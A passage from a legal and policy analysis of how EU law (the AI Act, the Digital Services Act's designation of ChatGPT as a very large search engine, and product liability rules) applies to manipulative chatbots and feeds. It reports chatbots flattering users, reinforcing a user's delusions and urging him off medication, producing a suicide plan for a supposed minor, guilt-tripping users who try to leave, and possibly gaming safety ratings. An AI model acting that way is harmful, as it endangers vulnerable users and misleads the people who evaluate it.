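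Article 55 did not apply until August, and telling users that ChatGPT was an AI would have made no difference. If the same thing happened now, OpenAI's commitments under the Code would require it to run evaluations at set points during development and to monitor the model after release. The Code's definition of harmful manipulation would still fit badly, because a model that agrees with everyone has no strategy and does not push the population in any particular direction. Damage to people's mental health is the more natural risk to assess.

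### Does the Act protect users of ordinary chatbots?

Brando Benifei, one of the two members who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, thinks it gives users real protection. He says that Article 5 binds all AI systems, and that the most successful chatbots, such as ChatGPT, also fall under the systemic-risk rules, which require companies to assess risks to public mental health (Besliu, 2025, *EU's Role in Teen AI Safety*).

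Besliu objects that many chatbots face only basic transparency duties. Because Article 5 includes the word "purposefully", regulators also have to look for evidence in internal documents that companies are unlikely to hand over. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member of the Parliament, told Besliu that the EU has strict rules for medical devices and even toys, but lets companies release chatbots that give psychological and medical advice.

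Benifei is right about the law. The ban applies to everyone, but most chatbot companies have no duty to test their products before release, as the following table shows.

| Product | Article 5 | Notice that it is an AI | High-risk duties | Systemic-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot built on a small model | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Companion chatbot built on another company's most advanced model | Yes | Yes | No | Only for the model's maker |
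| General assistant from the maker of such a model | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tool built on such a model to screen job applicants | Yes | Yes | Yes, from December 2027 | Only for the model's maker |

The Commission's broad reading of "purposefully" weakens the objection about internal documents, and significant harm is usually harder to prove than purpose. Benifei's point about mental health is correct for the largest models if the risk is specific to their advanced capabilities. That condition might not be met, since a lonely person can also become dependent on a much less capable model.

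Axel Voss, a Christian Democrat member of the Parliament, spoke to Besliu about the problem of smaller companies. He said one chatbot may refuse to discuss mental health while another does so without safeguards. The Code partly addresses this gap by requiring the maker of an advanced model to consider the products that others may build with it. A company that licenses the model for a companion app has no such duty, even though it writes the companion's personality and decides whether the companion will plead with users who try to leave.

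## ChatGPT as a search engine under the Digital Services Act

The AI Act's extra duties for the largest models mainly concern the model, while the DSA applies to the finished service, including its personality, its memory and the advertisements around it. But the DSA only applies if the service is an intermediary, and for almost four years after ChatGPT appeared, nobody knew for certain whether a chatbot could qualify as an intermediary. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (VLOSE), making it the first chatbot in the DSA's top tier.

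### Host, platform, search engine or none of them

An intermediary under the DSA transmits, caches or hosts information that its users provide. ChatGPT writes its own answers, so one view was that the DSA did not apply to it. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) traces this argument to Hacker, Engel and Mauer, who wrote in 2023 that people request information from a language model but hardly provide it. They also cited a Court of Justice judgment about eBay, under which a company can lose its status as a neutral host by promoting its users' content, which is a smaller role than writing it.

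Lorente and Gardhouse reply that users do provide their prompts, which ChatGPT stores so that people can return to old conversations. That would make OpenAI a host of the prompts, just as Luka may be a host of what Replika's users write. Hosts have few duties, however. Paying users can also create custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot with their own instructions and files, and publish them for anyone with an account. Like publishing characters on Character.AI, this arguably makes that part of ChatGPT an online platform. Ordinary conversations do not qualify as public content, because even a shared one is visible only to people with the link.

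The definition of a search engine covers more of what ChatGPT does. Under the DSA, a search engine lets people search, in principle, the whole web and can return results "in any format". ChatGPT can search the web and combine the results into one answer with links. Recital 119 of the AI Act describes a chatbot that works this way as a possible search engine.

The definition has a flaw because the DSA's list of intermediary services does not mention search engines. Lorente and Gardhouse classify search engines as hosts because they store queries. This reading is a little strained, since someone who searches Google for tomorrow's weather is not asking it to store the query. But lawmakers wrote duties specifically for search engines, so a court is unlikely to decide that the DSA covers no search engines.

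Lorente and Gardhouse also argue that ChatGPT is a search engine when it answers from its training alone, because it meets the same need. This is hard to reconcile with a definition that requires a search of websites, and the same reasoning would also cover a person who answers questions from memory.

### The Commission's "hybrid service"

The European Commission's published reasoning takes up two sentences of *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission describes ChatGPT as an AI system that responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and concludes that it is therefore "a hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine.

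Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, considers this defensible because the definition is not tied to a format and many people use ChatGPT as a search engine. He wrote two days later, before the Commission had published the decision itself. OpenAI did not contest the label, according to Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*. Contesting it would have been awkward, because the company's own transparency reports had treated ChatGPT as a search engine since 2024, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*.

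The label may even help OpenAI. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest technology companies, has its own definition of a search engine. Search Engine Journal reports that a Commission decision of July 2026 allows chatbots that meet that definition to qualify for access to Google's search data.

The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* argues that calling ChatGPT a platform would have shielded OpenAI, since the law protects platforms from liability for what their users upload. This probably overstates the effect of the label. Article 6 of the DSA protects a host only for information that a user provided, and OpenAI would still have to persuade a court that a user provided a sentence its own model wrote. If Lorente and Gardhouse are right that search engines are hosts too, OpenAI could try that argument under either label.

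The Commission's list of designated services gives ChatGPT 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, the number OpenAI reported, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). Google Search has 364 million and Bing 119 million. The Commission's notice states only that OpenAI declared at least 45 million. Vermeulen and Lemoine describe the 159.1 million as users of ChatGPT's search function, so the total number of ChatGPT users must be higher. An earlier figure of 120.4 million, for the six months to September 2025, also covered only search, as Jahangir noted in *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA* (2025).

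Under Article 33(6) of the DSA, OpenAI has four months from notification to comply, "i.e. by January 2027" according to the notice. Two first-day reports, Politis' *EU Places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox Under Stricter DSA Rules* (2026) and MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026), gave the deadline as the end of November, but that is only three months after the announcement. The new duties therefore did not yet apply in early December 2026.

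### Conversations without a search

Suppose the man who lives alone uses ChatGPT instead of a companion app. He asks whether the pharmacy is open late, and ChatGPT searches the web and gives him a link. He asks whether he can drink wine with his sleeping tablets, and it answers from its training. Then he writes that he dreads the evenings and asks it to keep him company. All three exchanges happen in one window within five minutes, but only the first involves a search.

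On a narrow reading, the designation covers only that first exchange. According to The Next Web, citing Politico, a request for the names of election candidates should fall under the DSA, while a conversation about whom to vote for may not. Christel Schaldemose, who helped negotiate the DSA for the European Parliament, said that emotional dependency and manipulative or addictive design in the chatbot fall outside the law's strongest obligations. She asked the Commission to clarify which rules cover them.

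The narrow reading has some legal support. The DSA applies only to intermediary services, and a chatbot keeping someone company is not obviously acting as an intermediary. The Commission has also designated services because of one feature before. It designated WhatsApp because its Channels feature had 51.7 million users, and Snapchat, as Vermeulen and Lemoine note, for its social network and not its messaging.

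Vermeulen and Lemoine nevertheless see room for a wider reading. The Commission's decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. Article 34 requires a company to assess risks from its service "and its related systems", and they think the chat function is arguably one of these. The Commission also claims in its notice the power to investigate "any related system".

The wider reading seems better for mixed conversations, because ChatGPT can start a search without the user selecting a search mode. If only the searches counted, OpenAI could reduce its duties by making the model search less often. The answer about the tablets would fall outside the DSA because the model had not looked it up, even though the danger to the man is the same.

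The argument is weaker for someone who talks to ChatGPT but never triggers a search. The Commission would have to show that the chat is related to the search engine in a way that matters for the risk, beyond sharing its name. It could avoid this difficulty with a chatbot inside a social network. A Commission source told Agence Europe that the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as Grok is (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*).

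### Assessing the risks of a conversation

OpenAI must complete its first assessment of ChatGPT's systemic risks by the January deadline. Mast expects the assessment to differ from Google's or a social network's, because chatbot developers already test their products in laboratory experiments. He thinks the developers should also study how people in the EU actually use chatbots.

Lorente and Gardhouse describe a New York Times investigation into a man whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced. The chatbot encouraged him to stop taking prescribed medication and take more ketamine, and he went through a prolonged psychological crisis. Records of long conversations might reveal this kind of manipulation, which a test made up of single questions would probably miss.

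OpenAI must also reassess the risks before it introduces high-impact "functionalities". A new feature that remembers a user's moods would probably count. It is less clear whether an update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users in April 2025 would, since OpenAI could argue that it had changed the model without adding a function. The assessment must also cover deliberate manipulation by outsiders, including web pages published to get ChatGPT to repeat their content.

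Some of the remedies Article 35 suggests, such as working with organisations that flag illegal posts, make little sense for a private conversation. Others are easy to apply to ChatGPT: OpenAI could measure how often it discourages people from ending a conversation, retrain the model and measure again. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now sees the designation as a chance to examine such design decisions, as the Commission has done with Meta's addictive design.

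Designation could also reduce OpenAI's work under the AI Act. OpenAI could cite the presumption in recital 118 of that Act to claim that its DSA assessment of risks to mental health, for example, satisfies the equivalent part of Article 55. It could hardly claim the same for biological weapons or loss of control, which a DSA assessment may not cover.

### Auditors and researchers

An independent auditor must check OpenAI's compliance at least once a year, though OpenAI chooses and pays the auditor. Auditing a chatbot is difficult because it can answer the same question differently each time. An auditor would have to run a large sample of conversations and decide how many bad replies are too many, because the DSA doesn't set a limit.

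OpenAI must publish its risk assessment within three months of receiving the audit report. If the first audit takes a full year from January 2027, the public may not see how the company rates the risk of emotional dependency until spring 2028.

Article 40 gives researchers two ways to get data. Article 40(12) gives them access to data that is already public on the service's interface. This is valuable on TikTok, but ChatGPT has little public content apart from custom GPTs. Article 40(4) is more useful for ChatGPT because it lets Ireland's regulator order OpenAI to give data to researchers the regulator has vetted. A team could use the data to study, for example, how the model's replies change when a user expresses distress in the hundredth message instead of the first. OpenAI has 15 days to object that the request would expose trade secrets or weaken security.

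AlgorithmWatch, a research and campaign group in Berlin, is already using Article 40(4) to study whether Google's AI summaries divert readers from news sites. Others have found the procedure difficult. Germany's regulator had received eight applications by the end of 2025, and researchers had withdrawn six of them, according to PPC Land.

### An answer without profiling

Article 38 requires an option without profiling. A video feed can easily provide one by ranking videos by popularity. Olaizola Rosenblat shows that this is difficult for ChatGPT because, when it searches, an algorithm selects which sources to fetch and cite, but the user sees a single written answer that doesn't show their order of priority.

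Olaizola Rosenblat thinks that ChatGPT's memory of earlier sessions should count as profiling. OpenAI might comply with Article 38 by letting users switch memory off and use a "temporary chat". But ChatGPT also draws on what users reveal in the current session, which may include their job, health, politics and mood. She considers it unclear how Article 38 applies to that information.

The fifteen-year-old might open a temporary chat, mention her age, say she hates how she looks and then ask what to eat this week. A reply that takes account of her remark about her looks could count as profiling under the GDPR, which defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate things such as a person's health, interests or behaviour. But a version of ChatGPT that ignored her earlier messages would be worse at conversation and more dangerous, because it might give a child a strict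 diet plan.

Perhaps the best solution is to apply Article 38 only to the choice of sources. ChatGPT would send only her question about food to the web search, but could still take her age into account when writing the reply. This would fit the DSA's definition of a recommender system, which concerns suggesting and prioritising information. But it would do little against manipulation, which depends more on how the chatbot words its reply.

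### Advertisements placed by topic

OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in 31 markets on 24 August 2026, a week before the designation. The ads appear as "sponsored" cards beneath the answers for people on the free and cheapest paid plans. OpenAI matches them to the topic of the conversation. Advertisers supply "context hints" describing the conversations, topics or keywords to which their products may be relevant.

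Under Article 39 of the DSA, OpenAI must publish a searchable archive of these advertisements, including who paid for each one and how many people it reached. If an advertiser targeted "particular groups of recipients", the archive must also show the main parameters used to select them. Olaizola Rosenblat wants this to include the context hints, because they would show whether a company can ask to appear beside conversations about symptoms or a troubled relationship. She expects OpenAI to resist by arguing that the requirement covers only advertisements aimed at groups of people.

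Marta, the indebted borrower, asks ChatGPT what happens when a payment bounces, and a card for a consolidation loan appears under the answer. The lender's choice of topic comes very close to choosing Marta herself, because she is the only reader of the conversation. OpenAI could argue that the lender chose only a subject, like a bank that advertises beside a magazine article on debt, but a magazine article has many readers, some of them merely curious. The hints ought therefore to be in the archive.

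OpenAI could also make a more technical argument. The DSA defines an advertisement as something presented "by an online platform", and its definition of recommender systems has the same limit. Read literally, these definitions mean that a search engine has neither advertisements nor recommender systems. That reading can hardly be right, because it would nullify the duties that Articles 38 and 39 impose on very large search engines that use recommender systems or show advertisements.

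Advertising also changes OpenAI's incentives, because each additional answer gives it a place to show another ad. OpenAI's risk assessment must take the advertising system into account.

### Which duties bind only platforms

The text of the DSA, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022), does not support PPC Land's claim that the advertising rules in Articles 26 and 28 are relevant to ChatGPT.

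| Article of the DSA | Subject | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | No manipulative interfaces | Online platforms |
| 26 | Labelled advertisements, and none based on profiling with sensitive data such as health | Online platforms |
| 27 | Explanation of recommender systems | Online platforms |
| 28 | Safety of minors, and no advertisements based on profiling them | Online platforms |
| 34 and 35 | Assessment and reduction of systemic risks | VLOPs and VLOSEs |
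| 37 | Independent audit | VLOPs and VLOSEs |
| 38 | Option without profiling | VLOPs and VLOSEs |
| 39 | Advertising archive | VLOPs and VLOSEs |
| 40 | Access to data | VLOPs and VLOSEs |

The ban on dark patterns and the specific duty to protect minors therefore do not apply to search engines. Whether Article 27 applies is slightly less clear, because Article 38 begins "In addition to the requirements set out in Article 27", which suggests that lawmakers assumed very large search engines had to meet those requirements too.

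Article 25 does not apply to search engines, but this may not matter much, because the article excludes practices that consumer and data protection law already cover. Article 28 does not apply to them either, which matters more, because it requires platforms that minors can use to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for them. If Character.AI is a platform for its published characters and too big for the small-company exemption, it has this duty for that part of its service. As a search engine, ChatGPT does not have this duty, although it has several times as many users in the EU as Character.AI has worldwide.

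Custom GPTs offer one way around this. If they make part of ChatGPT an online platform, Articles 25 and 28 apply to that part regardless of how many people use it. The fifteen-year-old would then be better protected when talking to a stranger's "study buddy" GPT than to ChatGPT itself. OpenAI could reply that custom GPTs are a minor feature that people cannot use without the main service. The definition of a platform excludes such features under certain conditions.

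The more reliable route is through Articles 34 and 35, whose suggested measures include redesigned interfaces, age checks and parental controls. But a duty to reduce risks is looser than a ban such as Article 25, which a platform breaches by using a manipulative interface. Under Articles 34 and 35, OpenAI could admit that ChatGPT sometimes makes users feel guilty about leaving and still argue that its precautions, taken together, are reasonable and effective.

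### Chatbots that remain outside

The designation does not change the legal status of most chatbots. After the August decision, the list of very large search engines included Google Search, Bing and ChatGPT, but not Claude or the separate Gemini app. Mast expects other chatbots with similar search functions to be designated too once they pass the threshold.

Chatbots may take longer to pass the DSA's threshold of 45 million monthly EU users than their popularity suggests. The DSA counts a person as a user of a search engine only if they have submitted a query and "been exposed to" information "indexed and presented" in response. If an assistant has 100 million monthly users in the EU, but only 40 million of them ask something that makes it search the web, it falls five million short on a strict count. Lorente and Gardhouse would count everyone who uses ChatGPT, since any prompt might trigger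 a search, but the words "been exposed to" suggest that only people who actually saw such information count.

A search-enabled chatbot below the threshold has only the DSA's basic duties, such as publishing transparency reports. A companion chatbot like Replika that only converses with users is not a search engine, however many users it gains. A company could also keep a chatbot out of the top tier by leaving out web search, even though searching the web is probably one of the less manipulative things a chatbot does.

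### A category for chatbots?

The Commission must evaluate the DSA by 17 November 2027 and can propose amendments then. The main argument for giving chatbots their own category is that the present test depends on whether they search the web. People worry that chatbots flatter, mislead or create dependency, which they can do without searching. João Pedro Quintais, a law professor at the University of Amsterdam, describes ChatGPT as part search engine, part platform and part something like a publisher of its own content. The DSA has no category for the publisher role.

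Lawmakers could define the new category as services that converse with the public and apply versions of Articles 25 and 28 to it directly. They could impose stricter duties on providers of companion chatbots for lonely people or children, starting at a lower number of users. They could also state that a company is not exempt from liability for what its own model writes, which would settle a question Lorente and Gardhouse leave open.

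Supporters of the existing categories prefer to interpret them broadly. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued for designation six months before it happened, on the grounds that the DSA is based on risk and that what a service does matters more than how it is built. The Commission had already interpreted the word "provider" functionally when it fined X in December 2025. A functional reading of "in any format" is reasonable. But *Searching for Answers* also treats economic harm to news publishers as evidence for the classification, which is a mistake because designation under Article 33 depends on the type of service and its number of users, and the risks become relevant only afterwards.

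Even when broad interpretation produces a sensible result, it leaves companies unsure which of their products the text covers, and each new chatbot can lead to another argument about what counts as a search. If a court eventually rejected the wider reading of "related systems", years of supervision of ChatGPT's conversations could lose their legal basis. Mast also warns that the boundary between the DSA and the AI Act is unresolved. At best, he suggests, the AI Act would deal with risks in the model and the DSA with risks in the service as people use it.

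A new category has drawbacks too. The DSA is built on the idea that companies handling other people's content deserve some protection in return for taking care, which does not apply to a company that writes the content itself. A loosely defined category would also include every bank's customer-service bot. Compliance is expensive as well. Verfassungsblog cites estimates of 150 million dollars and 260 million euros a year for a single large platform. The lower estimate comes from the research arm of an industry association. Duties that expensive would close most small companion apps, although the duties could vary with size, as they already do under the DSA.

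On balance, the designation was a sound use of the law for ChatGPT's search function, but a new category would be a better basis for regulating its conversations with users. Adding one would be slow, since the DSA took 38 months from the Commission's proposal to full application. At that pace, an amendment proposed in November 2027 would apply from January 2031.

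## Enforcement, proof and compensation

Under the AI Act, the authority responsible for a suspected case of manipulation depends mainly on who built the underlying model. National market surveillance authorities, which check whether products comply with EU law, normally enforce Article 5. But on 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained exclusive responsibility for some systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. The AI Office now supervises AI systems that are VLOPs or VLOSEs or form part of one. It also supervises AI systems that come from the same company or group as the general-purpose model they run on, with some exceptions, such as AI in regulated products.

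Under the DSA, the Commission alone enforces the systemic-risk duties of very large services. Each member state has a Digital Services Coordinator, which supervises the other services established there.

| System | Enforces Article 5 of the AI Act | Enforces the DSA |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok's feed | AI Office | Mainly the Commission |
| ChatGPT | AI Office | Mainly the Commission |
| Video app with ten million EU users | National authority | Coordinator where the company is established |
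| Companion chatbot built on another company's model | National authority | Coordinator, if the DSA applies at all |
| Chatbot of Marta's lender, built on another company's model | National authority | Nobody, because the DSA does not apply |

A national authority that suspects a system on the AI Office's list can ask the AI Office to investigate it. The amended Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the AI Office four months to announce that it will use its powers or explain why it will not.

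A company that breaches Article 5 of the AI Act can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is whichever is lower. An authority could fine a start-up with €2 million in revenue no more than €140,000, and a medium-sized company with €50 million no more than €3.5 million. Both amounts are less than the €5 million Luka had to pay over Replika under the GDPR, which has no such rule for small firms. The AI Act's maximum fine is higher than the GDPR's for a company as large as Google, but not for a typical companion start-up.

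The DSA's maximum fine is 6 percent of worldwide turnover. Under either law, the Commission can add daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover to force a company to comply. Under the AI Act, a national authority can also order a company to correct or withdraw a system within 15 working days.

### How many countries have an authority

Many member states missed the deadline of 2 August 2025 for naming their AI Act authorities. On 17 June 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, counted nine states that had designated both required types of authority: Cyprus, Denmark, Finland, Hungary, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Malta and Slovenia. Another twelve, including France and Germany, had only draft laws, announcements or one of the two authorities, and the remaining six had none of these.

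Only one of the two types of authority, the market surveillance authority, matters for Article 5. The other approves the bodies that certify high-risk systems. Spain, for example, has had a specialised AI agency since 2023 but was in the middle group because it had not yet decided who would approve those bodies.

Other counts use different measures. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found eight national contact points on the European Commission's list in March. The Commission's undated page *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* also shows eight, three of them awaiting final national adoption. *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) counts 41 market surveillance authorities across 30 European countries as of 1 September, including some that the Commission does not yet list. That total is a poor measure of how many countries are ready, because Ireland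 alone has designated 15.

The number of states with a market surveillance authority in late 2026 is probably somewhat above ten of the 27. Poland's lower house passed its law in June, and Germany's bill was before parliament. A designated authority may still lack staff who can test a chatbot. Because the AI Office supervises TikTok and ChatGPT, these gaps mainly affect smaller companion apps, for which the DSA also offers little help.

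### Two very different records

By early December 2026, no authority appears to have publicly opened a manipulation case under Article 5. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that member states shared their experiences with prohibited practices at an AI Board meeting on 18 November. National authorities must report to the Commission each year on prohibited practices and the measures they took. There may therefore be inquiries that the public does not know about.

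The AI Office has had more urgent work. This autumn the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, including how many had happened and where they affected the EU. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when its new powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). But in November the Act's Advisory Forum, which Lazaro Cabrera now co-chairs, discussed companion chatbots as a possible subject for its advice.

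The DSA has produced more enforcement. The first DSA case the Commission closed concerned addictive design. In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, in France and Spain. The Commission opened proceedings that month and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok withdrew them, and in August the Commission made the withdrawal binding, without a fine.

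In December 2025 the Commission issued its first DSA fine, €120 million against X, nearly two years after opening the case. The decision rests partly on Article 25's ban on deceptive design, which the Commission found X's blue tick had breached. This is probably the closest either law has come to penalising manipulation, although the case concerned a deceptive icon rather than a recommender feed or a chatbot conversation.

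The Commission took about seventeen months to go from preliminary findings to that fine. At the same pace, TikTok would receive a decision on addictive design in July 2027. Buza and Galdino de Magalhães Santos (2026) report in *Global Digital Policy Roundup* that in November the Commission also issued preliminary findings against the shopping platform Temu.

### What evidence the authorities can get

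The AI Act's strongest powers to obtain evidence apply only to high-risk systems. For those, national authorities can get full access to documentation and training data, and sometimes to source code. The Act clearly limits these powers to high-risk systems, although the Commission's page on market surveillance authorities doesn't mention the limit. Feeds and companion chatbots are not normally high-risk, so a national authority investigating one under Article 5 has to use its general powers over products.

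Those powers come from the EU's 2019 Market Surveillance Regulation and are still useful. An authority can demand technical information, inspect premises and obtain a product under a cover identity, which the AI Act allows it to do remotely. An official could open an account posing as a lonely user, talk to the companion chatbot every evening for two months and record how it responds when he says goodnight.

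The AI Office can order a company to give it access to any system the Office supervises, explain how the system works and preserve data, whether or not the system is high-risk. If a company has compared users who received clingy messages with users who did not, the AI Office could demand the results. A national authority could ask for them too, but would have to argue that its general powers cover such records.

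Article 73 of the AI Act requires only providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, including deaths. Makers of advanced models have a separate reporting duty. A small company that offers a companion chatbot and learns of a user's suicide has no duty under the AI Act to tell any authority. Its employees can report the death, and EU whistleblower law protects them if they do.

Under the DSA, the Commission can require very large services to hand over data and explain their algorithms, and vetted researchers can apply for data about systemic risks. The AI Act gives independent researchers no comparable right. Under the GDPR, users can request a copy of their own data, which should include their chatbot conversations, but this will not show them how the chatbot treated other users.

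### Why manipulation is hard to prove

*Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026), a discussion paper for the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, argues that the existing rules contain the right principles but will be very difficult to apply to companion chatbots, including general assistants that people use for emotional support.

One reason is that chatbot conversations are private, so regulators cannot look through them as they can a public feed. Short tests may also miss the problem. Goutbeek describes tests by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which ChatGPT produced a suicide plan after 65 minutes of conversation with an account posing as a thirteen-year-old. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less effective in long conversations.

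A complete record of a user's conversations can be powerful evidence. The parents of Adam Raine, an American sixteen-year-old who took his own life, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their complaint alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in its conversations with him, a count nobody could have made by testing ChatGPT from outside.

The effects also differ between users. Goutbeek points out that a model may flatter lonely people while giving balanced answers to factual questions, or plead with users not to leave, but only in some languages. Models trained mostly on English text may be less safe in some of the EU's 24 official languages. An authority that tests in English could clear a chatbot that manipulates people in Estonian. The company can also replace the model before the investigation ends.

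The hardest problem is that nobody can observe what would have happened without the chatbot. In the earlier example, a companion with a million users pushes one in 100,000 of them, or ten people, into serious self-harm. If another two in 100,000 would have harmed themselves anyway, the authority sees 30 cases and cannot tell which ten the chatbot caused.

The company could find out more by switching off the clingy messages for a random half of its users. Even then, a difference between 30 cases in one group of a million users and 20 in another could easily be due to chance. With four million users in each group, 120 cases against 80 would be fairly strong evidence that the messages had an effect. Few companion chatbot companies have eight million users, and a company that did would have little reason to publish the result.

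Medical research could fill part of the gap, but according to Goutbeek, studying a chatbot's clinical effects on psychiatric patients would mean classifying it as a medical device, with registration and approval requirements. The same patients can already use the chatbot at home without these requirements.

### Would monitoring solve the problem?

Goutbeek concludes that enforcement will be "near-impossible" unless somebody systematically monitors chatbots for addictive and manipulative features. He proposes an independent body modelled on Euro NCAP, which crash-tests cars and publishes star ratings. It would test how chatbots respond in long conversations, during crises and when users try to leave. Companies would compete for good ratings, and authorities could use the results as evidence.

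Ratings can work without legal force, as they have for cars. In research that Goutbeek cites, five-star cars had a 23 percent lower proportion of serious injuries than two-star cars. But a crash test measures roughly the harm that matters, because a dummy's injuries closely resemble a driver's. A test with a simulated user can show that a chatbot begs people to stay, but not that a real person became ill as a result. Regular testing would therefore help an authority much more in proving a manipulative technique than in proving significant harm, the element on which most Article 5 cases would probably fail. Companies might also tune their chatbots to do well in the test.

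"Near-impossible" also overstates the difficulty. De Freitas and colleagues documented manipulative goodbyes on five apps without the companies' help, and Italy, acting on other grounds, stopped Replika from processing users' data within days. The Commission's guidelines do not require proof of intent under Article 5, which Goutbeek treats as a major obstacle.

Defenders of the present rules can argue that it is too early to judge them. The AI Office has had its new powers over chatbots for only four months. The first DSA fine came 27 months after the act began to apply to the largest services, and a comparable wait would put the AI Office's first decision in late 2028. No court has interpreted "purposefully" or "significant harm" in Article 5, so the threshold for a violation may be lower than critics fear. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's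 vice-president for technology, has called the AI Act a strong basis for dealing with AI and promised to keep enforcing it.

Axel Voss, the member of Parliament who warned about smaller chatbot companies, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, although he was mainly talking about companies losing control of their models.

The rules are new, which is a good explanation for the lack of decisions, but not for why a companion chatbot company has no duty to report a death or why researchers cannot study its data. Those gaps will remain unless lawmakers close them, however experienced the authorities become. Pliauškaitė reports in *Notes from the IAPP Europe* that the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November, which covers dark patterns and addictive design.

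### Complaining about a chatbot

Anyone with grounds to believe that a company has breached the AI Act can complain to a market surveillance authority. The complainant does not have to be the victim, so the lonely man's sister could complain on his behalf. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act does not entitle her to a decision or him to compensation. If their country has not designated an authority, she may have nowhere to send the complaint. The DSA also lets users complain to their national coordinator, and gives them a right to be told what happens to the complaint.

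The Commission's guidelines state that people can also rely on Article 5 directly in national courts and ask for an injunction. A judge could then order a company to stop a banned practice before any authority has acted, but the person suing would have to prove that the practice meets every element of the ban.

### Who would pay for the harm

The AI Act contains no right to compensation. The Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to deal with this, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Voss, who led Parliament's work on the proposal, says the Commission has neglected AI liability since. Other members have proposed adding liability rules to fill gaps in the AI Act.

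The directive would have given users of companion chatbots limited help. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence, but only about high-risk systems, and presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. The user would still have had to prove that the output caused the injury, which is the hardest step when the user was already depressed.

The revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 is more promising. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software, even if people use it online or for free. The injured person must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

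The damage can include psychological harm, but only if it is medically recognised. A diagnosed eating disorder would count for the fifteen-year-old with the video app, but lost sleep or a month of unhappiness would not. The man who lives alone would need a diagnosis of something like depression, since loneliness is not an illness. Marta could not use the directive because her loss is purely financial. She could instead use the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, which has entitled consumers to remedies such as compensation since a 2019 amendment.

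The Product Liability Directive also makes proof easier. If a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. Article 5 of the AI Act might be such a rule, though no court has yet ruled on this. If it is, an authority's decision against a companion chatbot could help every injured user.

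Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, but the claimant must still show that the presumed defect or link is likely. In the example of the 30 users who harmed themselves, the chatbot caused ten of the cases, so on the statistics alone each user has only a one-in-three chance of being among the ten. An authority might reasonably take the product off the market on those figures, even if all 30 users lost in court. A user whose conversations show the chatbot encouraging self-harm would have a much better claim.

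Companies will probably also argue that the harm came from words, not from software. The directive's preamble says that information is not a product. In 2021 the Court of Justice rejected a claim under the old directive by a woman who had followed a newspaper's advice to leave grated horseradish on her skin for hours instead of minutes. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. Bad advice from a chatbot resembles that case. A companion chatbot built to detect when users say goodbye and make them feel guilty for leaving looks more like a faulty design, so a claim is stronger if it concerns the design.

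Article 54 of the DSA lets users seek compensation for damage caused by a breach, so the fifteen-year-old could also claim against TikTok. National courts cannot contradict a Commission decision under the DSA. If the Commission issues a final decision that TikTok broke the law, she would not have to prove the breach herself, but she would still have to show that it made her ill.

### Suing together

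Few people will sue over a manipulative app by themselves. Under the Representative Actions Directive of 2020, designated organisations such as consumer associations can sue on behalf of many consumers at once. The directive covers breaches of the AI Act, the DSA, the GDPR, and consumer and product liability law. An organisation can seek an injunction, compensation or both, but it can claim compensation only where another law provides a right to it. For a breach of the AI Act alone, that other law is usually national liability law.

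An injunction is easier to obtain, because the organisation does not have to show that any particular consumer suffered a loss or that the company was at fault. In a case under Article 5 of the AI Act, it would still have to show that significant harm was at least reasonably likely. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has no such requirement, so a consumer association would do better to sue under that directive if it wanted to stop a companion chatbot from making people feel guilty about going to bed.

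## Two proposals: the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act

On 17 September 2026, the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which contains the first EU rules written specifically for AI companions. On 11 November, it proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. That directive is currently the law that gives a consumer association its best chance against a companion chatbot that makes people feel guilty about going to bed.

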